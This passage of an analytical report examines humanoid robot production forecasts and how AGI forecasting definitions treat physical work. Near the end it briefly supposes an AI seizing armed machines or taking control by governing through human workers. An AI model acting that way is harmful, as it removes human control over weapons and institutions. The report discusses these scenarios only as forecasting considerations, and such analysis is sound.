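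Tesla's progress toward its target will also test estimates of how many robots a car factory could make. The target is a million robots in place of 100,000 cars, or ten robots per car. Todd's calculation by weight gives about nine, *AI 2027* assumes one, and Denain and Rivière's figures for floor space give slightly less than one. If Fremont reaches the target, Todd's method will look much better than it does now, but if production levels off near 100,000 robots a year, the lower estimates will have been right. Success at Fremont would not prove that every car factory could do the same, because suppliers that can support one factory would be overwhelmed if the whole industry converted.

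As of 8 November, Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026), which tracks the company's official documents, had found no price and no figure for the number of robots built at Fremont. Tesla lists the Fremont line as in "early ramp" and warns in its reports that installed capacity is not the same as current production. The first robots go to the academy, so they will add nothing to outside production for some time. According to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026), Musk said at the December meeting that he expected a useful robot to be made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. Tesla plans its first deliveries to other companies at about the same time, mainly for dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs.

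Tesla can afford to wait longer than most companies. Infobae reports that it expected to invest more than $25 billion in 2026, up from about $8.5 billion in 2025, although this also pays for robotaxis and other projects. Its third-quarter profit fell by 43 per cent, partly because of this spending. Tesla is building a second robot factory in Texas, with a long-term target of 10 million robots a year.

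### China's lead, and signs of a bubble

China leads in both buying and making humanoid robots. IDC attributes about 78 per cent of first-half shipments to China, while Smart Analytics Global attributes 97 per cent to Chinese makers. The figures probably differ because IDC counts robots where they are sold, which would mean that about a fifth of the robots went abroad.

American robot makers depend on China for parts too. In September Tesla approved the Chinese companies Tuopu, Sanhua and Joyson, which uses AgiBot's G2 for assembly work, as mass-production suppliers for Optimus. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), a Russian report on Tesla's October investor call, lists limits on supplies of Chinese rare-earth magnets among Optimus's unsolved problems. A government that controls magnet exports could slow a rival country's robot programme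 even if its own software were worse.

Global Times counts more than 140 humanoid makers in China, yet the five largest companies shipped 85 per cent of the world's humanoids in the third quarter. The others shipped about 2,400 robots between them, fewer than 20 each on average. China's economic planning agency had already warned in November 2025 that too many similar robots could flood the market. Many of these companies will probably fail or merge.

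The build-up could continue through a shake-out because the leading companies already have substantial revenue. Unitree, which also sells four-legged robots, made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. AgiBot took in nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half, about $300 million, or at most roughly $30,000 for each robot it shipped. The bigger risk is that demand for robots for shows, research and collecting training data runs out before they are good enough for ordinary jobs.

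### Forecasts for 2030, 2035 and 2050

Market researchers expect growth to slow. IDC forecasts about 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, and Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million. Output would have to grow by about 75 per cent a year to reach IDC's figure from 54,000 in 2026. Omdia forecasts 2.6 million a year by 2035. If IDC and Omdia are both right, growth would drop to under 40 per cent a year after 2030.

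At Tesla's target of 20,000 robots a week, Fremont alone would make twice as many in a year as IDC expects from the whole world in 2030, and Tesla hopes to reach that rate about two years earlier. Denain and Rivière's figure of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is also well above IDC's, but they assume a demand shock. The market researchers seem to expect gradual improvement, so their forecasts are a reasonable guide if robotics continues as it is, but not if AI solves the software problem.

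Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, reports that RBC Capital Markets projects a market of $9 trillion by 2050, with more than 60 per cent of it in China. This figure is a "total addressable market", or what customers might spend if they bought robots for every suitable use, and is usually far more than actual sales. At $20,000 each, a price Musk has suggested for Optimus, $9 trillion would buy 450 million robots, which would take more than 170 years to make at the rate Omdia expects for 2035.

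Investment banks also have a financial interest in such forecasts, since they earn fees when companies sell shares, and Unitree recently listed in Shanghai. Research firms sell their reports to the industry, and AgiBot used Omdia's ranking and forecast in a press release. These interests don't make the forecasts wrong. But a projection for 2050 depends almost entirely on when robots learn to do unfamiliar work, and nobody can predict that date from sales of robots that work as theme-park guides.

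## Whether forecasting questions about AGI require a robot

Some forecasters estimate when particular abilities will arrive, because sales figures cannot show when robots will learn unfamiliar work. The best-known of these forecasts are for AGI, and recent medians run from 2027 to 2050. The medians vary partly because definitions of AGI differ. Some require a system to handle objects, others leave out manual work, and a few are unclear about it.

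### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two long-running questions about general AI. In late October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first general one. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second.

Only the general AI question involves a robot. It requires "general robotic capabilities", which an AI can demonstrate by assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The two questions also differ in other ways.

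| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test (passing as human) of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on sentences that take common sense to interpret, and a score in the top quarter on a school mathematics exam | At least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average |
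| Other skills | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Physical work | None | Assemble the model car |
| Human standard | A typical graduate could easily do everything | At least some humans could do everything |

The robot test is narrow. The AI can use any suitable actuators, such as two arms bolted to a workbench, and has to succeed only once. The robot does not have to walk, lift heavy loads, last for years or cost less than a worker. It needs fine control because a model kit has many small parts, but it would still fall far short of doing most manual jobs.

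Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, requires one "unified" system to meet all the criteria. An AI company with a chatbot that passes the exams and a separate control network that builds the car would have to show that both were parts of a single system, for example by having the AI describe its progress during assembly. A credible statement by the developers or a vote by a small committee can also resolve the question, so forecasters may get their answer without anyone seeing a finished car.

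### Why the gap is not a forecast for robotics

The two medians are three years and two months apart. Robotics may not account for the whole gap, because the general AI question also has different exams and a harder conversation test. An AI that could build the car might still fail that test, which involves two hours of hostile questioning.

The weakly general date is also a poor measure of when AI will master cognitive work, because forecasters have to guess whether anyone will run an old video-game test and how Metaculus will judge the results. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than forecasters had expected in early 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) later showed October 2026, and by June 2026 the median had moved to June 2028, even though AI had improved a great deal. In the October forecast, a quarter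 of the probability fell before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some users may not have updated their predictions, while others may think a qualifying system already exists but nobody has officially recognised it.

The gap has also shrunk quickly. In June 2026, the Metaculus median for general AI was February 2033, more than four and a half years after the median for weakly general AI. By late July, the medians were October 2032 for general AI and August 2028 for weakly general AI, a little over four years apart. Between June and October, the general AI median moved 27 months earlier and the weakly general median nearly ten months.

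Forecasts on a separate Metaculus question suggest that robotics explains only part of this shift. The median for *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* moved six months earlier, from August 2030 in June to February 2030 in October. Building a computer is much like building a model car, so if new confidence in robots had caused the whole shift, this date should probably have moved further. The evidence is weak because only about 20 people had answered the computer question.

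Even if the two AGI questions differed only in the car requirement, the gap between their medians could be a misleading estimate of the delay it adds. Suppose three futures are equally likely. In the first, AI meets every other criterion in 2027 but cannot build the car until 2033. In the second, it meets all the criteria in 2030, and in the third, it meets them all in 2035. The median date is 2030 without the car requirement and 2033 with it, a gap of three years, but the requirement adds six years in the first future and none in the other two.

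A clean comparison would need the same people to answer two questions at the same time, with identical wording except that only one requires the AI to build the car. Forecasters could also estimate the delay directly, by saying how many months they expect between an AI that meets all the other criteria and one that can also build the car. Learning about the economy would take further questions about when a robot that can do this would become cheaper than a worker and when factories would have made millions of them.

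Metaculus asks how long it will take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence, and the median forecast is 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. The forecasts therefore imply that superintelligence will probably arrive before general AI, which has to pass some exams, hold a conversation and build a model car. It is more likely that the forecasts conflict because different people answered the questions, since only 357 forecasters estimated the 28 months.

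### Definitions based on jobs and tasks

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) uses a definition of AGI that largely leaves out manual work. An AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions.

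These dates assume AGI arrives before 2100. The expert panel's median was an 80 per cent chance that most of its members would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), so that person's median date without the assumption would be later than 2050.

FRI's experts therefore expect AGI without robots about 20 years later than Metaculus users expect general AI with a robot. The forecasters are different people, but FRI's question also sets a higher standard for cognitive work. Beating the best tenth of lawyers, engineers and managers at their jobs is much harder than passing the exams and conversation test in the Metaculus question, and it may take far longer than teaching a robot to build a model car.

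The word "mainly" could also mean that some physical work counts, since most jobs include some tasks that people must do in person. An architect works mostly at a desk but also inspects building sites. If the AI has to do the architect's whole job, it needs either a body or a person to visit the site with a camera.

AI Impacts includes all manual work in its definition of high-level machine intelligence, which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because the machines must be unaided, human labour directed by AI doesn't count. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts reports that the 2,778 researchers it surveyed in late 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. For full automation of labour, when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, the researchers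 gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both definitions require robots, so robots cannot explain the 69-year gap. People seem to give much later dates when they think about whole occupations than when they think about tasks, which is another reason to distrust small differences between questions with different wording. Both definitions concern what machines could do, so neither requires factories to have made enough robots to replace everyone.

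AI Impacts also asked researchers about physical tasks, including folding laundry, assembling any LEGO set and wiring a new house. The researchers gave at least even odds that AI could fold laundry and assemble LEGO within ten years, but expected house wiring to take longer. An electrician works in cramped and varied spaces, while a LEGO set comes with standard parts and a diagram. Readers can learn more about robots from forecasts for individual tasks like these than from a single date for AGI.

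OpenAI's definition is harder to classify. Cotra quotes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Whether this includes robots depends on how one measures "most". By Barnett's count, remote work is about 34 per cent of the American total, so an AI that did only remote work would fall well short of half. If value means pay, the AI could pass the halfway mark only if remote work paid nearly twice as much per hour as other work (34 × 1.94 ≈ 66).

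Disputes about whether AGI has arrived often skip this difficulty. When the writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition, Cotra replied that it still couldn't do some useful cognitive work, such as managing a profitable vending machine. She didn't mention physical work, such as restocking the machine, which a chatbot also can't do. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a working definition of AGI close to Cotra's milestone of AI that could survive without people. But his definition concerns only what AI is capable of, so AI could meet it before anyone had built the robots and factories that her milestone also requires.

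| Milestone | What AI must do | Physical work required | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass a conversation test, two exams and a video-game test | None | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Pass harder conversation, knowledge and programming tests | Assemble one model car | November 2030 |
| FRI, AGI | Beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Little or none | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
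| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | All manual tasks | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | All manual jobs | 2116 (2023 survey) |
| OpenAI, AGI | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Depends on how "most" is measured | None; it is a company definition |

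The forecast dates do not get later as the definitions require more physical work. FRI's definition requires little or no manual work and high-level machine intelligence requires all of it, yet their median dates are at most three years apart. The AI Impacts survey is also three years old, and its respondents might well give earlier dates today.

### Questions about the robots themselves

Denain and Rivière announced a series of robotics questions with Metaculus alongside their April 2026 report on production. The Metaculus list *Questions by exmateriae*, which includes the announcement, showed these forecasts in mid-October.

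| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When commercial robots can build IKEA furniture on their own | November 2029 | 32 |
| When commercial robots can build a personal computer on their own | February 2030 | 23 |
| When general-purpose robots can build a small house on their own | August 2032 | 16 |
| A $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031 | 60% | 21 |
| Chinese makers' share of high-precision reducers by the end of 2030 | 67% | 11 |
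| An army deploys 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone before 2031 | 40% | 62 |
| Russia or Ukraine deploys a million ground robots in one year before 2031 | 25% | 40 |
| Most drone deliveries in any one year before 2031 | 500 million | 12 |

The furniture and computer dates both come before Metaculus's median for general AI, even though those two questions require a robot that people can buy. If these forecasts are right, the model car requirement is unlikely to be the main cause of delay. It could still push the general AI date back somewhat, because the AI has to meet every criterion at once. For example, if the robotic criterion had a 71 per cent chance of being met by November 2030, and the other criteria together had an independent 71 per cent chance, the chance of meeting them all would be about 50 per cent.

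Forecasters expect robots to be able to build a house two and a half years after they can assemble a computer. A computer fits on a table and has standard parts, while building a house requires moving around a site and lifting heavy materials. Those abilities are closer to what an automated economy would need, although a robot that can build a new house may still be unable to repair an old power station.

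The $500 billion project would cost about 20 times what Tesla planned to invest in 2026, so a 60 per cent chance implies that forecasters expect governments or companies to treat robots as a strategic industry. Forecasters are more cautious about military robots. They cite an expected 30,000 ground robots for Ukraine in 2026, which would have to grow about 2.4-fold a year to reach a million in 2030. These robots don't have to look human, so the question is more relevant to an AI seizing armed machines than to an AI replacing repair workers.

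Two other questions concern robots for ordinary buyers. In October 2025, the forecast from 23 people on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was that 3.47 million humanoids would be sold for domestic tasks before 2031. That looks high. If shipments grew by the same percentage each year, from about 54,000 in 2026 to the 510,000 that IDC forecasts for 2030, makers would ship only about 1.1 million humanoids for all purposes over those five years.

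Metaculus forecasters now give a 74 per cent chance, up from 45 per cent in October 2025, that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030. Many robots already cost less than that, so the harder requirement is learning from video, which Rodney Brooks doubts will be enough for dexterous work.

### Comparing dates that mean different things

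Mixing up these definitions can produce errors of decades. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy takes four to five years to double for the first time, counting from when machines can replace every worker. The September 2027 date for AGI is for a system that needs no body, so it would be a mistake to combine the two and expect a doubled economy by about 2032. Using the general AI date would also be a mistake, because assembling one model car falls far short of replacing every worker.

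An AI that governs through human workers could take control long before machines can do every job, so AI Impacts' date of 2116 for full automation does not mean that AI cannot seize power this century. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for automated coding, which involve no robots, are more relevant to when such an AI might exist.

Metaculus forecasters don't seem to expect AGI to bring an industrial explosion quickly. The median forecast from 35 of them was that the world economy would be growing at 7.4 per cent a year five years after AGI. At that rate output doubles in just under ten years, compared with about one year in Binder's automated economy. These forecasters may expect robots to arrive much later than AGI, or they may expect robots but doubt that growth would be so fast. We can't tell which from the growth rate alone.

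Forecasters can avoid the confusion by giving separate dates for cognitive and manual work. Cotra, for example, allows a year or two between AI that beats experts at all remote work and robots that take over the physical work. Lee can then accept her date for remote work and dispute how soon the robots follow.
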